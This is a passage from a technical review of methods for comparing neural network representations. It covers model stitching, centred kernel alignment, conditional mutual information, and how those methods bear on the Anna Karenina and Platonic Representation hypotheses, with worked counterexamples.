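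This definition suits an engineer who will run only one of two networks and cares only about average results. It is less suited to comparing what the networks represent, because it treats two readings with independent errors as sharing as much information as an original and its copy. In *Comparisons of Signals*, Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024) study a stricter comparison, in which one signal is better than another only if it is more valuable whatever other signals the user may have. They prove that each outcome of the better signal must either reveal the state or determine the outcome of the worse one. The coin readings do neither, so neither reading is better in this sense. For example, a user who already has the first reading would rather have the second than see the first again.

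### Whether a perfect stitch proves screening off

Almudévar and Ortega apply these ideas to stitching. The sender network, with representation Z₁, supplies the first layers, and the receiver network, with representation Z₂, supplies the last layers. The stitch is the trainable map between them. Z₁ screens off Z₂ from the label Y if Z₂ adds no information about Y once Z₁ is known, that is, if I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = 0. Almudévar and Ortega call two representations strictly functionally similar when each screens off the other from Y.

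They call Z₁ perfectly stitchable into Z₂ if some stitch gives the stitched network the same loss as the receiver on its own. Their central proposition is that, if the receiver's last layers make the best possible use of Z₂, Z₁ is perfectly stitchable into Z₂ exactly when Z₁ screens off Z₂. Two representations are therefore functionally similar exactly when each is perfectly stitchable into the other.

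Almudévar and Ortega require stitching in both directions because one is often much easier. A network's own fifth layer is a perfect stitch from its fourth-layer representation to its fifth, but the reverse stitch may be impossible if the fifth layer discards information. They trained stitches both ways for 12,459 pairs of layers and divided each stitched network's accuracy by the receiver's own. The two ratios were nearly equal for many pairs but far apart for many others, so they use the lower ratio as their score.

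Half of the proposition is sound if "the same loss" is changed to "no greater loss". The proof in the appendix makes this change and assumes that the stitch can approximate any function. The change is necessary because the stitch may be unable to match the receiver's loss exactly, even when the sender's representation screens off the receiver's. Suppose the sender's representation records the coin exactly, while the receiver takes a reading that is wrong 10% of the time and always gives the reported side a probability of 90%. The receiver's loss is 0.47 bit. A stitch that passes on the true side gives a loss of 0.15 bit, and no fixed map gives exactly 0.47.

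With that adjustment, screening off guarantees a perfect stitch, for much the same reason that garbling is enough in Blackwell's theorem. If Z₁ screens off Z₂, one can draw a random imitation of Z₂ from its distribution given Z₁. Once Z₁ is known, the real Z₂ has no further connection to the label, so the receiver's last layers do equally well on the imitation. Choosing the best value for each Z₁, instead of drawing one at random, cannot raise the loss.

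The two coin readings are a counterexample to the other half. The sender represents one reading and the receiver represents the other. The receiver's last layers give the reported side a probability of 90%, the best anyone can do with one reading. A stitch that passes on the sender's reading has a loss of 0.47 bit, exactly the receiver's own, and the same is true in reverse. The two representations are therefore perfectly stitchable both ways, but each adds 0.21 bit of information about the coin to the other.

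The error is in the last step of the proof. Almudévar and Ortega correctly derive that

H(Y | Z₁) ≤ H(Y | Z₂),

so the sender's representation leaves no more uncertainty about the label than the receiver's does. They conclude that Z₂ adds nothing to Z₁. But what Z₂ adds is H(Y | Z₁) − H(Y | Z₁, Z₂), and the inequality says nothing about the uncertainty that remains when both are known. For the coin, it reads 0.47 ≤ 0.47, while the two readings together leave only 0.26.

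None of the paper's assumptions excludes the example. The stitch is as simple as possible, so the assumption about its power does not rule the example out. Almudévar and Ortega mention deterministic encoders among their theoretical constraints, and the example can satisfy this too. If the input contains the coin and both readings, and each network copies one reading and drops the rest, then both representations and the label are fixed functions of the input.

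If stitching works perfectly in both directions and each receiver makes the best possible use of its own representation, then the inequality holds both ways. The two representations therefore carry equal amounts of information about the label, which is a weaker result than encoding the same content. Real last layers don't use their representations perfectly, so a stitched network may match the receiver's loss even if the sender's representation carries somewhat less information about the label.

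Almudévar and Ortega also state a version for limited predictors, which the coin does not refute. They prove that the usable information Z₂ adds to Z₁ equals the best stitched loss minus the receiver's own loss, or zero if that difference is negative. The result depends on their chosen family of predictors, which contains the receiver's last layers applied to Z₂ and the same layers applied to a stitched Z₁, but no predictor that combines the two. "What Z₂ adds" therefore means how much better Z₂ would be as a replacement for Z₁. For the coin readings it is zero, since no predictor in the family can detect when they disagree.

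### From fine tasks to coarse ones

Almudévar and Ortega also argue that two representations that are functionally similar for a fine task are functionally similar for any coarser task, meaning one whose answer follows from the fine answer. For example, representations that are functionally similar for naming a bird's species should also be functionally similar for telling warblers from thrushes. This is correct under their strict definition, because if Z₂ adds nothing about the species once Z₁ is known, it cannot add anything about a fact that the species determines.

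The argument for limited predictors is weaker. It relies on the inference that equal loss on a fine task implies equal loss on a coarse one. This fails in an example with four equally common species: a streaked warbler, a plain warbler, a streaked thrush and a plain thrush. For 90% of pictures, the first representation records only whether the bird is a warbler or a thrush. For the other 10%, it records only whether the bird is streaked or plain. The second representation has these proportions reversed. Each always leaves two equally likely species, so each has a loss of 1 bit on the fine task of identifying the species. A stitch that copies the recorded word is perfect in both directions. But on the coarse task of telling warblers from thrushes, the first representation has an average loss of 0.1 bit and the second has 0.9 bit.

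Trained networks may seldom differ in this way. To test the prediction, Almudévar and Ortega used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes that fall into 20 broader groups. They kept networks trained on the 100 classes fixed and trained new linear last layers to name the 20 groups. Functional similarity was consistently higher for the groups than for the classes, with a few exceptions, all among very similar pairs, that they attribute to noise in training the stitches. Guessing may account for a little of the difference, since it is right 5% of the time with 20 groups but only 1% with 100 classes. The test also favours the prediction, because networks trained on the same 100 classes have probably kept much the same distinctions.

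If fine tasks are better evidence than coarse ones, the strongest evidence should come from the finest task, reconstructing the input or everything the other representation retains about it. Almudévar and Ortega checked how often pairs of layers with a given reproduction score had a stitching accuracy ratio above 0.95. That share approached 100% as the reproduction score did. But many pairs with poor reproduction also had high ratios, so a high ratio was weak evidence that one representation could reproduce the other.

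The same experiments covered some popular measures that compare representations without training a stitch. For networks made of fully connected layers, centred kernel alignment scores closely followed how well rotating and uniformly rescaling one representation could reproduce the other (R² = 0.937). A measure that compares the distances between inputs followed this almost as closely (R² = 0.912). All the networks were image classifiers, and Almudévar and Ortega compared only networks of the same broad type. They did not test transformers, the design behind current language models.

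### Labels predicted without error

The coin's difficulty disappears when the label can be predicted without error. If Z₁ leaves no uncertainty about the label, there is nothing for Z₂ to add. More generally,

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) ≤ H(Y | Z₁),

so one representation can never add more than the uncertainty that the other leaves. For two independent readings of a fair coin, the amounts are as follows.

| How often each reading is wrong | Information in one reading | Uncertainty it leaves | What the other reading adds |
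|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.19 bit | 0.81 bit | 0.14 bit |
| 10% | 0.53 bit | 0.47 bit | 0.21 bit |
| 1% | 0.92 bit | 0.08 bit | 0.06 bit |
| Never | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

An engineer can use this bound without training a stitching layer. If a network's average loss is 0.05 bit, its representation leaves at most 0.05 bit of uncertainty about the label, so no other representation of the same pictures can add more than that. She should measure the loss on new pictures, because a network that has memorised its training set can have almost no loss on that set but a large loss on other pictures.

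The bound supports a limited form of the original claim. The shape system and the plumage system hold the same information about the species on pictures where both identify every species correctly. So does any other system that makes no mistakes on those pictures, whether it relies on the bill, the feathers or a caption in the corner of the photograph.

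## Same function with a different internal arrangement

Almudévar and Ortega distinguish what information a representation encodes from how it encodes that information. Two networks can compute the same function from the same information but arrange that information differently. This complicates comparisons of representational geometry (the pattern of distances or angles between the representations of different inputs), because geometry depends on both the information and its arrangement.

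A network with two linear layers and no non-linear step between them is enough to demonstrate the problem. Its output for an input x is W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the tables of weights in the two layers. The values between the layers, h = W₁x, are its hidden representation. Now take any invertible matrix G, meaning a linear map that another linear map, G⁻¹, can undo. Replace W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹. The output becomes

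W₂G⁻¹GW₁x = W₂W₁x,

so the altered network agrees with the original on every possible input, inside or outside the training data. Its hidden representation is now Gh. Anyone who has Gh can recover h by applying G⁻¹, so the two representations hold the same information in Shannon's sense. They are also equally good for every linear predictor, since a predictor can absorb G⁻¹ into its own weights.

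But the distances can change enough to reverse which photographs are closest. Suppose h has two values, and G multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 0.1. Three photographs have the hidden values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3), so the first photograph is closer to the second than to the third. G moves the second photograph to (10, 0) and the third to (0, 0.3), so the first is now much closer to the third.

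### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing the geometry of two networks' representations. To compute the linear version, a researcher runs the same n inputs through both networks and puts the hidden values in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. She subtracts each column's average from its entries. Then, for each network, she multiplies every pair of rows together (a dot product) to measure how similar the two inputs' representations are. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two resulting lists of similarities. An equivalent formula is

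CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. The score lies between 0 and 1. Rotating a representation, or multiplying all of it by one number, leaves the score unchanged.

Stretching some directions more than others does change it. Let X contain two uncorrelated hidden values, each with a variance of 1, and let Y contain the same values multiplied by 10 and 0.1. Then XᵀX has n in both diagonal places and zeros elsewhere, so ‖XᵀX‖ = √2 n. The diagonal entries of YᵀX are 10n and 0.1n, which gives ‖YᵀX‖² = 100.01n². Those of YᵀY are 100n and 0.01n, so ‖YᵀY‖ is almost exactly 100n. The score is therefore

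CKA = 100.01 / (√2 × 100) ≈ 0.71,

although the function and the information are the same as before, when the score was 1. In a wider layer the drop can be much larger. With 512 uncorrelated values of equal variance, multiplying just one of them by 100 reduces CKA to about 0.05.

Kornblith and colleagues intended this effect. They accept that inserting a matrix and its inverse doesn't seem to change how a network operates. But they prove that a measure which ignores all such changes gives the same score to every full-rank representation with at least as many units as there are inputs, which makes it useless for wide layers. They add that training by gradient descent is sensitive to scale, and that networks with different random starting weights develop similar directions of greatest variation. These are good reasons to count scale when matching up the layers of separately trained networks,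 a task on which CKA did better than earlier measures, but they don't justify reading a lower score as a difference in information. Kornblith and colleagues also point out that the statistic underlying CKA does not estimate mutual information.

CKA can be interpreted in terms of what a limited predictor can extract from a representation. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) fit the best linear readout from each of two representations to the same target, penalising large weights, and measure how well the readouts' outputs agree. Linear CKA equals the average agreement, suitably normalised, over targets that assign uncorrelated random numbers to the inputs.

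In the example above, suppose the target is one of the two hidden values. The readout from the original representation reproduces either value at its full size. With the same penalty, the readout from the stretched representation outputs 100 times the first value but only a hundredth of the second. The stretched representation still contains the second value, and a readout with a large enough weight could restore it, but the penalty discourages large weights. If the penalty applies to the size of the readout's output instead of its weights, the same calculation gives a measure based on canonical correlations. This measure ignores every invertible linear map, so the stretched pair scores 1.

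### A unit that later layers ignore

Inserting G rearranges information without adding any. Adding a hidden unit with any incoming weights and all outgoing weights set to zero also leaves the function unchanged, but it can add information to the representation. For example, if the original hidden layer recorded only a bird's shape, the new unit could record the colour of its cap. Comparing the two networks' outputs could not reveal this added information, because the output does not depend on the new unit.

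CKA does not reliably show how much information has been added. If an ignored third value is added to two others, all uncorrelated and with variance 1, CKA between the old and new representations is 2/√6, or 0.82. This is higher than the 0.71 for the stretch, which added no information. If the ignored value is ten times smaller, CKA is 0.99998, yet the new representation still contains the whole value, and a linear probe could recover it by multiplying by 10.

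### All the solutions of a linear network

Braun, Grant and Saxe (*Not all solutions are created equal*, ICML 2025) worked out every internal arrangement that gives a two-layer linear network the smallest possible squared error on its training data. Their analysis applies when the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output.

Invertible matrices alone do not generate all of these solutions. Some directions in the input matter to the task, some vary in the training data but don't matter, and some never vary there. The first layer may pass on irrelevant directions as long as the second layer ignores them or cancels their effects. Braun and colleagues distinguish four classes of solution by what the network minimises besides the training error, measuring the size of each minimised quantity by its sum of squares.

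| Class of solution | What else the network minimises | Geometry of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Size of the overall map W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden values on the training inputs, plus size of W₂ | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Fixed by the training data |

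Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if the training data fully determine the similarities between inputs, and task-agnostic if those similarities also depend on the network's particular weights. The training data determine a task-specific representation except for rotation and reflection, which don't change distances.

Braun and colleagues illustrated the freedom in the first two classes with 16 items arranged in a hierarchy, in which a pea, for example, is a living thing, a plant and a vegetable. The network had to output every category an item belonged to. They found a solution with no training error in which the hidden values of the 16 items formed a picture of an elephant, so the similarities between items had nothing to do with the hierarchy. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items closer in the hierarchy had more similar representations. The minimum weight-norm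 solution reflected both the hierarchy and the statistics of the input.

Conversely, two networks can have identical representations but compute different functions, for example when they share the same first layer but differ in the second. Klabunde and colleagues therefore warn that functional and representational similarity scores do not necessarily correlate.

Braun and colleagues then tested common comparison methods on networks that moved at random among solutions. One method was linear regression from one network's hidden values to another's, which researchers often use to compare models with brains. The fit was slightly better on average when the two networks computed the same function, but it depended mainly on the classes of solution involved. Because the task had four training inputs and two outputs, a task-specific representation could vary in at most two independent directions,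 while a task-agnostic one could vary in four. The task-agnostic representations therefore predicted others well, even those of networks that computed a different function, but task-specific representations predicted them badly. Correlations between the networks' tables of similarities fluctuated unpredictably whenever either representation was task-agnostic. A linear decoder fitted to a network's initial hidden representation also soon failed as the network moved to other solutions, though the network's function never changed.

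### Noise in the weights

Braun and colleagues considered three pressures that might explain why trained networks often have representations that reflect their task, even though many other arrangements work equally well. One is good performance on new data, which depends only on the product W₂W₁. Another is robustness to noise in the input. This also depends only on the product, because the noise adds an expected error proportional to the product's size. Inserting G and its inverse doesn't change the product, so neither pressure determines the hidden geometry.

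Noise in the weights is different. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error is a constant plus a multiple of

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X here holds the training inputs. This is the quantity that minimum representation-norm solutions minimise, so among networks with the smallest training error, only those solutions are the most robust to noise in the weights. They are all task-specific.

The stretching example shows how a different internal arrangement can make the output more sensitive to errors in the weights. If the output is the sum of the two hidden values, both outgoing weights are 1 before the stretch and must be 0.1 and 10 after it. A small random error in the outgoing weight of the enlarged value then has ten times its former effect on the output, as does an error in the incoming weights of the shrunken value. The expected squared error in the output from each layer's noise becomes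 about 50 times as large.

Sharing a function does mean sharing information in one case. If two linear networks learn from the same data, reach the smallest possible training error and are both as robust as possible to noise in their weights, their hidden representations of the training inputs must be rotations or reflections of each other, so each determines the other. This conclusion depends on the robustness as well as the shared function. Braun and colleagues suggest that training methods that favour small weights may push networks towards such solutions, but they describe this as a bias of training, not a general principle.

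Braun and colleagues also ran simulations with non-linear networks that set negative hidden values to zero. Not every G works in these networks, because mixing values before the non-linear step is not the same as mixing them afterwards. Rescaling individual units by positive factors still works, including the stretch by 10 and 0.1. The researchers took a network with 1,024 hidden units that recognised handwritten digits and altered its weights until the hidden values for 1,024 training pictures formed an image of two elephants. The network still gave each training picture the same label as before, though its scores for the labels could change.

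Other alterations preserved the outputs exactly. Braun and colleagues rescaled units, duplicated them while halving their outgoing weights, or added units whose outgoing weights were zero. With almost no noise in the weights, these networks made no more errors on test pictures than the originals, but with more noise their performance deteriorated faster. Networks with duplicated units deteriorated less than the other altered networks because the duplicates' errors partly averaged out. In networks with added units, noise made the zero weights nonzero, so the added units' activity affected the output.

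### From close representations to a successful stitch

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove a link in the other direction, from similar representations to similar usefulness. Let R be the receiver's own average squared error. Let A be the average squared distance between the receiver's representation and the best linear approximation to it from the sender's. Finally, suppose that moving the representation by some distance never moves the output of the receiver's last layers by more than κ times that distance. Then the best linear stitch has an average squared error of at most

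R + κ²A + 2κ√(AR) = (√R + κ√A)².

The proof uses the stitch that most closely reproduces the receiver's representation. Its typical discrepancy is √A, which the last layers can magnify by at most κ. In the worst case, the magnified discrepancy adds fully to the receiver's own typical error, √R, so the stitched network's typical error is at most √R + κ√A. The best stitch for the task does at least as well. If √R is 0.3, √A is 0.1 and κ is 2, the limit is 0.5. If κ is 20, the limit rises to 2.3, which may be too loose to be useful.

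The theorem assumes squared error, a linear stitch and a finite κ. Insulla and colleagues note that a similar bound holds for other families of stitch, with A redefined as the best the family can achieve. The bound uses what they call kernel alignment, which differs from CKA. It measures how much of the receiver's variation a linear map can recover from the sender, so stretching the sender's values does not change it. For the stretched pair, A is zero and the theorem guarantees a stitch as good as the receiver, even though CKA is only 0.71.

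A high CKA does not guarantee a good stitch. Suppose the sender records two uncorrelated values of variance 1, and the receiver records the same two plus an independent third value with a standard deviation of 0.1. CKA is 0.99998. If the receiver's last layer ignores the first two values and multiplies the third by 10, its output depends entirely on a value the sender lacks. If the task requires exactly that output, the receiver makes no error, but no stitch can do better than always outputting the average. The bound correctly allows a squared error as high as 1, the full variance of the target, because A is 0.01 and κ is 10.

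Insulla and colleagues add that a successful stitch does not imply close alignment. For example, the two coin readings with independent errors can replace each other perfectly, but neither can reproduce the other. They also show that when the receiver's remaining part is a single linear layer, the best linear stitch has exactly the same error as the sender with its own best linear readout. This is because the stitch and the receiver's layer together can form any linear map, provided the layer can produce every combination of outputs. A stitch at that point therefore measures how good the sender's representation is for the task, not how closely it resembles the receiver's.

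### What geometry reveals about information

Geometric differences partly reflect how networks were made. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, compared 35 vision models trained on the same collection of photographs. They grouped the models into families by architecture and training method, then checked whether each similarity measure gave higher scores within families than between them. The gap was 3.95 standard deviations for a measure that correlates the distances between inputs, and 3.91 for linear CKA. Linear regression from one representation to another separated the families less clearly. We would expect this if part of the geometric difference were only in arrangement, which a linear map can undo, but the experiment did not measure information directly.

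A researcher who finds a low CKA can check for this by fitting maps in both directions, using non-linear maps if linear ones fail, and testing whether each representation reproduces the other without error.

A CKA of exactly 1 is stronger evidence. It means that the two tables of similarities are proportional, so one representation is a copy of the other that may have been rotated, reflected, shifted or uniformly rescaled, ignoring units that never vary. The two must then hold the same information about the inputs tested, although a shape system and a colour system would also score 1 if shape and colour always matched in the test, with every square red and every circle blue. A score just below 1 does not guarantee that the information is the same. If the faint third value in the stitching example recorded the metal token on an X-ray scan, two diagnostic networks could have a CKA of 0.99998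 even though only one had any information about the token.

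## How networks are stitched, and what success was taken to show

Stitching directly tests whether either of two networks can work with the other's representation, which a geometric score such as CKA does not measure.

### The procedure

A typical experiment joins the sender's first layers to the receiver's last layers in seven steps:

1. Train the two networks separately, or take two that someone else has trained.
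2. Cut each network at a chosen layer, keeping the sender's layers before the cut and the receiver's layers after it.
3. Freeze both parts.
4. Insert a stitch that turns the sender's representation into a list of numbers of the size that the receiver's next layer takes.
5. Train only the stitch.
6. Test the stitched network on held-out data.
7. Compare its score with a baseline, usually the receiver's own score.

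Let f stand for the sender's first layers, g₁ for the receiver's first layers and g₂ for its last layers. The receiver alone computes g₂(g₁(x)), while the stitched network computes g₂(s(f(x))), where s is the stitch. Bansal and colleagues define the stitching penalty as

penalty = min over s of L(g₂ ∘ s ∘ f) − L(g₂ ∘ g₁),

where L is a network's loss or error rate, the small circles join layers into a chain, and s can be any stitch of the permitted kind. If the receiver gets 5% of the test pictures wrong and the stitched network gets 8% wrong, the penalty is 3 percentage points. A penalty of zero or less means that the sender's layers are at least as good for this receiver as its own. (The 2021 preprint has "non-negative" here, which reverses the sign. Its experiments treat a negative penalty as an improvement.)

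A sender and receiver are stitch-compatible if the stitched network does at least as well as a stated baseline. Researchers often accept a small penalty, but what counts as small depends on the receiver. For a network with 5% error, 3 more percentage points of error means 60% more mistakes. A large penalty may not mean the two are incompatible, because training may have failed to find the best stitch.

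### What the stitch learns to match

In task-loss matching, the experimenter trains the stitch so that the whole stitched network's outputs match either the true labels or the receiver's own outputs. If the receiver gives a picture of an Ovenbird, which is a warbler, a 70% chance of being a thrush, training on true labels pushes the stitch towards "warbler", while training on the receiver's outputs pushes it towards the same mistaken 70%. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) tried both and found that the results were very highly correlated. They chose to use the receiver's outputs.

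Direct matching uses neither the labels nor the receiver's last layers. The experimenter runs the same inputs through both networks, puts the sender's representations in a table Z₁ and the receiver's in a table Z₂, and looks for the matrix M that minimises

‖Z₁M − Z₂‖².

Fitting an unrestricted linear stitch this way is ordinary least-squares regression, so a formula gives the answer without gradual training. The experimenter runs the stitch's output through the receiver's last layers only after the fit is done, to see how well they perform.

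The two objectives can favour different stitches. Suppose the receiver's representation holds two unrelated values: background brightness, with a variance of 100, and bill length, with a variance of 1. The last layers use only bill length. If the stitch can pass on just one number, direct matching will keep brightness, because leaving it out would add 100 to the mean squared error, while leaving out bill length would add only 1. Task-loss matching will keep bill length. Csiszárik and colleagues similarly limited their stitches to 4, 8 or 16 independent directions. Task-loss matching clearly did better than direct matching under the same limit, so they concluded that the directions with the most variation are not necessarily those with the most information for the task.

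### Why the stitch has to be weak

With a powerful enough stitch, the experiment would reveal almost nothing about the sender. If the sender passed on the raw pixels, a stitch that could compute anything could copy the receiver's first layers, and the penalty would be zero. The same would be true of any sender whose representation preserves the whole image. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, noted that a map from an invertible representation to any other always exists, so the interesting question is whether a simple one does.

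Without a stitch, the experiment would be too strict, because even two networks that differed only in the order of their units would fail it. When Lenc and Vedaldi joined image classifiers without a map between them, the combined network was wrong on more than 99% of pictures.

For networks that process images, the usual compromise is a 1×1 convolution. Many of these networks keep a grid of positions at each layer, with a list of values, called channels, at each position. A 1×1 convolution applies the same small linear map to the channels at every position. With 64 channels in and 64 out, it needs 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, not counting any constants it adds. An unrestricted linear map between two 32 × 32 grids with 64 channels each would need about 4.3 billion. The 1×1 convolution can mix channels but cannot move information between positions, so it would fail to repair a representation whose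 positions had been shuffled, even though shuffling does not affect CKA.

Bansal and colleagues tried larger stitches that also drew on neighbouring positions, in windows up to 9×9, and found little change in test error. They preferred the 1×1 version because it can be merged with the layer next to it, so the stitched network has the same architecture as the networks it came from.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the stitch itself could make up for a bad representation, by using an untrained sender with random weights. In later layers the penalty was high, so a stitch of this size could not. In early layers the penalty was low. Success there is weak evidence that training gave two networks similar features, because random features do nearly as well. The control also showed that retraining all the layers after the cut, instead of only a stitch, could fail to distinguish a trained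 sender from a random one.

### The first stitched networks

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching to find out whether different networks "capture the same visual information". They called the stitched convolutional neural networks (CNNs) "Franken-CNNs". The receiver was AlexNet, trained to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 classes. There were three senders, one trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a collection of photographs of scenes), and one on a mixture of the two. They trained each stitch on ImageNet pictures. AlexNet alone was wrong 43% of the time, and the stitched networks had the following error rates.

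| Sender's layers kept | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on both | Sender trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 1–2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 1–3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 1–4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 1–5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers were interchangeable and generic, while the fifth was more specialised for its task. Even the worst hybrid was far better than guessing, which would be wrong 99.9% of the time.

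Lenc and Vedaldi defined equivalence more strictly than they tested it. They called two representations equivalent if some map approximately turns the first into the second for every picture. But they trained and judged the stitches by classification, so a good score did not show that a stitch had reproduced AlexNet's representation. The difference mattered in another experiment in the same paper, where they turned pictures upside down and trained linear maps to correct the representation. From the third layer onwards, maps trained on classification led to far fewer errors than maps trained to reproduce the original representation, even though the latter reproduced it more closely.

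### Different starting weights and different tasks

Csiszárik and colleagues asked whether one network can do its task with another's representation. They treated this as a question of functional similarity, separate from whether the two sets of activations are alike. They trained pairs of networks that had the same architecture but started from different random weights. Two of the architectures sorted the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The third, Inception V1, identified 40 yes-or-no attributes in the celebrity face photographs of CelebA.

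With task-loss matching, the stitched networks often did as well as the receiver. The worst results came from stitches after the first layer of ResNet-20, one of the CIFAR-10 networks, and even these kept 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Wider versions of ResNet-20 stitched better. Direct matching worked well at many layers but made accuracy collapse at several others. It was still a useful starting point for task-loss training, which sometimes got stuck on poor stitches when it began from random ones.

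A successful stitch did not need a high CKA. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself, starting with a stitch that changed nothing, then trained the stitch to keep the network accurate while making CKA between the original and stitched representations as low as possible. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy hardly changed. For comparison, ordinary stitches between separately trained networks had average CKA scores of about 0.9.

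The most striking result came from a sender trained on ImageNet and a receiver trained on faces. The stitched network had 99.8% of the receiver's accuracy when the cut was at an early layer and 97% when it was at the deepest layer tested. Csiszárik and colleagues point out that these figures are less impressive than they look because most of the 40 attributes are unbalanced. Always giving the more common answer would reach 87.6% of the receiver's accuracy. The deepest stitch kept about three-quarters of the receiver's advantage over that baseline.

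Success at the deepest layer also has a simpler explanation. In the standard Inception V1, only an averaging step and one linear layer follow that layer. A linear stitch there can do much the same job as a new linear classifier trained on the sender, for the reason Insulla and colleagues gave. The result therefore shows that features learned from ImageNet are good for recognising facial attributes, but it gives little reason to think that the face network had learned the same features.

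### Good networks and better ones

Bansal and colleagues worked independently of Csiszárik and colleagues and drew a broader conclusion. In their first experiments, they tested six image classifiers on CIFAR-10, including ordinary, narrow, wide and very deep residual networks and a transformer. For each classifier, they stitched together two networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Stitching added at most 3 percentage points of error at any layer. The results were similar when the two networks had learned from separate sets of pictures. Bansal and colleagues call networks that can be stitched at every layer with little added error "stitching-connected", and conjecture that nearly all networks trained in the same way have this property.

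Bansal and colleagues next compared supervised networks with self-supervised ones, which learn features from unlabelled pictures. SimCLR, for example, trains a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same photograph. After this training, a simple classifier learns to predict labels from the features. On ImageNet, they stitched three self-supervised senders to a supervised receiver with the same architecture. The penalty was at most 5 percentage points. Some loss was to be expected with SimCLR, because its own accuracy was 68.8%, while the other networks were all close to 75%.

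Bansal and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network and SimCLR. CKA between the two networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points, and stitching worked in both directions. They inferred that the representations differed only in directions that don't matter for classification.

The difference would be superficial in their sense if the two networks held the same information in different arrangements, or if one held extra information that the receiver's last layers ignore. But a low CKA with a low penalty would be just as likely if the networks identified the classes from different but equally good evidence.

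Training labels mattered less in early layers than in late ones. Bansal and colleagues trained one sender only to distinguish animals from objects, and others on CIFAR-10 labels of which 10%, 50% or all were random. Except in the sender trained on entirely random labels, the first half of the layers worked about as well for the ten-class receiver as the receiver's own layers, while later layers worked less well. Untrained early layers also stitch well, so some of the first half's success may have had little to do with what the senders had learned.

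A third group of experiments put better representations into weaker networks. A sender trained on 25,000 pictures improved a receiver trained on 10,000, while one trained on 5,000 made it worse, especially in the middle layers. Training the sender for longer also helped. A wide sender improved a narrow receiver, but not the reverse.

Bansal and colleagues point out that this need not have happened. A network trained on few pictures might have relied on simple features, such as the presence of sky, and one trained on many on complex features, such as a furry ear, which the weaker network's last layers could not use. They describe the better representations as improved versions of the same ones. But if the last layers do better with the sender's representation than with the one they were trained on, they must be getting something from it that they could not get from their own.

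### The Anna Karenina scenario

Bansal and colleagues set their results against two extreme possibilities. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every successful network has its own internal workings, incompatible with those of the others. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. The name comes from the first line of Tolstoy's novel, in which all happy families are alike. They present their experiments as evidence for the second scenario, and their argument can be set out as follows:

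1. If successful networks learn roughly the same representations, one network's first layers should work in another with little loss.
2. If successful networks learned very different representations, stitching them would fail.
3. Stitching succeeded, with penalties of at most a few points.
4. The stitch was too weak to have produced this success by itself.
5. So successful networks learn roughly the same representations.

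The data directly support the third step, for image classifiers that mostly shared an architecture. The control with untrained senders supports the fourth step, at least in later layers. The first step is plausible, and Insulla and colleagues' theorem gives conditions under which it holds.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which Bansal and colleagues did not test. They state that two networks with the same architecture and very different representations would fail to be stitching-connected. But the only sender they deliberately chose to be different was an untrained network, which was also bad at the task. To test that step, they would have needed two networks that were both good at the task and known to use different information. In theory, such a pair can be stitched perfectly, as the two coin readings with independent errors can.

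How strongly a successful stitch supports similarity depends on this second step. Suppose similar networks stitch successfully 95% of the time. If good but different networks do so only 10% of the time, a success multiplies the odds of similarity by 9.5. If they do so 90% of the time, it multiplies the odds by only about 1.06.

The third and fourth steps alone support a more limited conclusion. The sender's representation contains the information the receiver's last layers need to identify the class almost as well as they do from their own input, and a simple map makes that information usable. When both networks also have low loss, their representations must hold nearly the same information about the class. The networks may still use different cues and represent different things besides the class.

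Bansal and colleagues would count part of this limit as an advantage. They imagine adding 1,000 random, useless values to a representation. CKA would fall, but a stitch could discard the extra values, and in their view the representation would not have changed meaningfully. That is reasonable if the only concern is how well a network classifies. But a stitch can discard a value that records a hospital's metal token just as easily, so a low penalty does not show whether the sender represents the token.

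### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as neural networks grow and learn from more data and more tasks, their representations converge, even if some learn from images and others from text. It extends the Anna Karenina scenario by proposing that they converge on a statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall, with images and sentences as the shadows.

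Huh and colleagues use stitching as supporting evidence. They cite the results of Lenc and Vedaldi, and of Bansal and colleagues, as earlier signs of convergence, along with work in which a single linear map from a vision model to a language model was enough for the pair to caption pictures and answer questions about them. Their own main evidence is geometric. For each item in a collection, they find its nearest neighbours in two models' representations and calculate what share of the neighbours are the same. The score is 1 if the neighbours are always the same.

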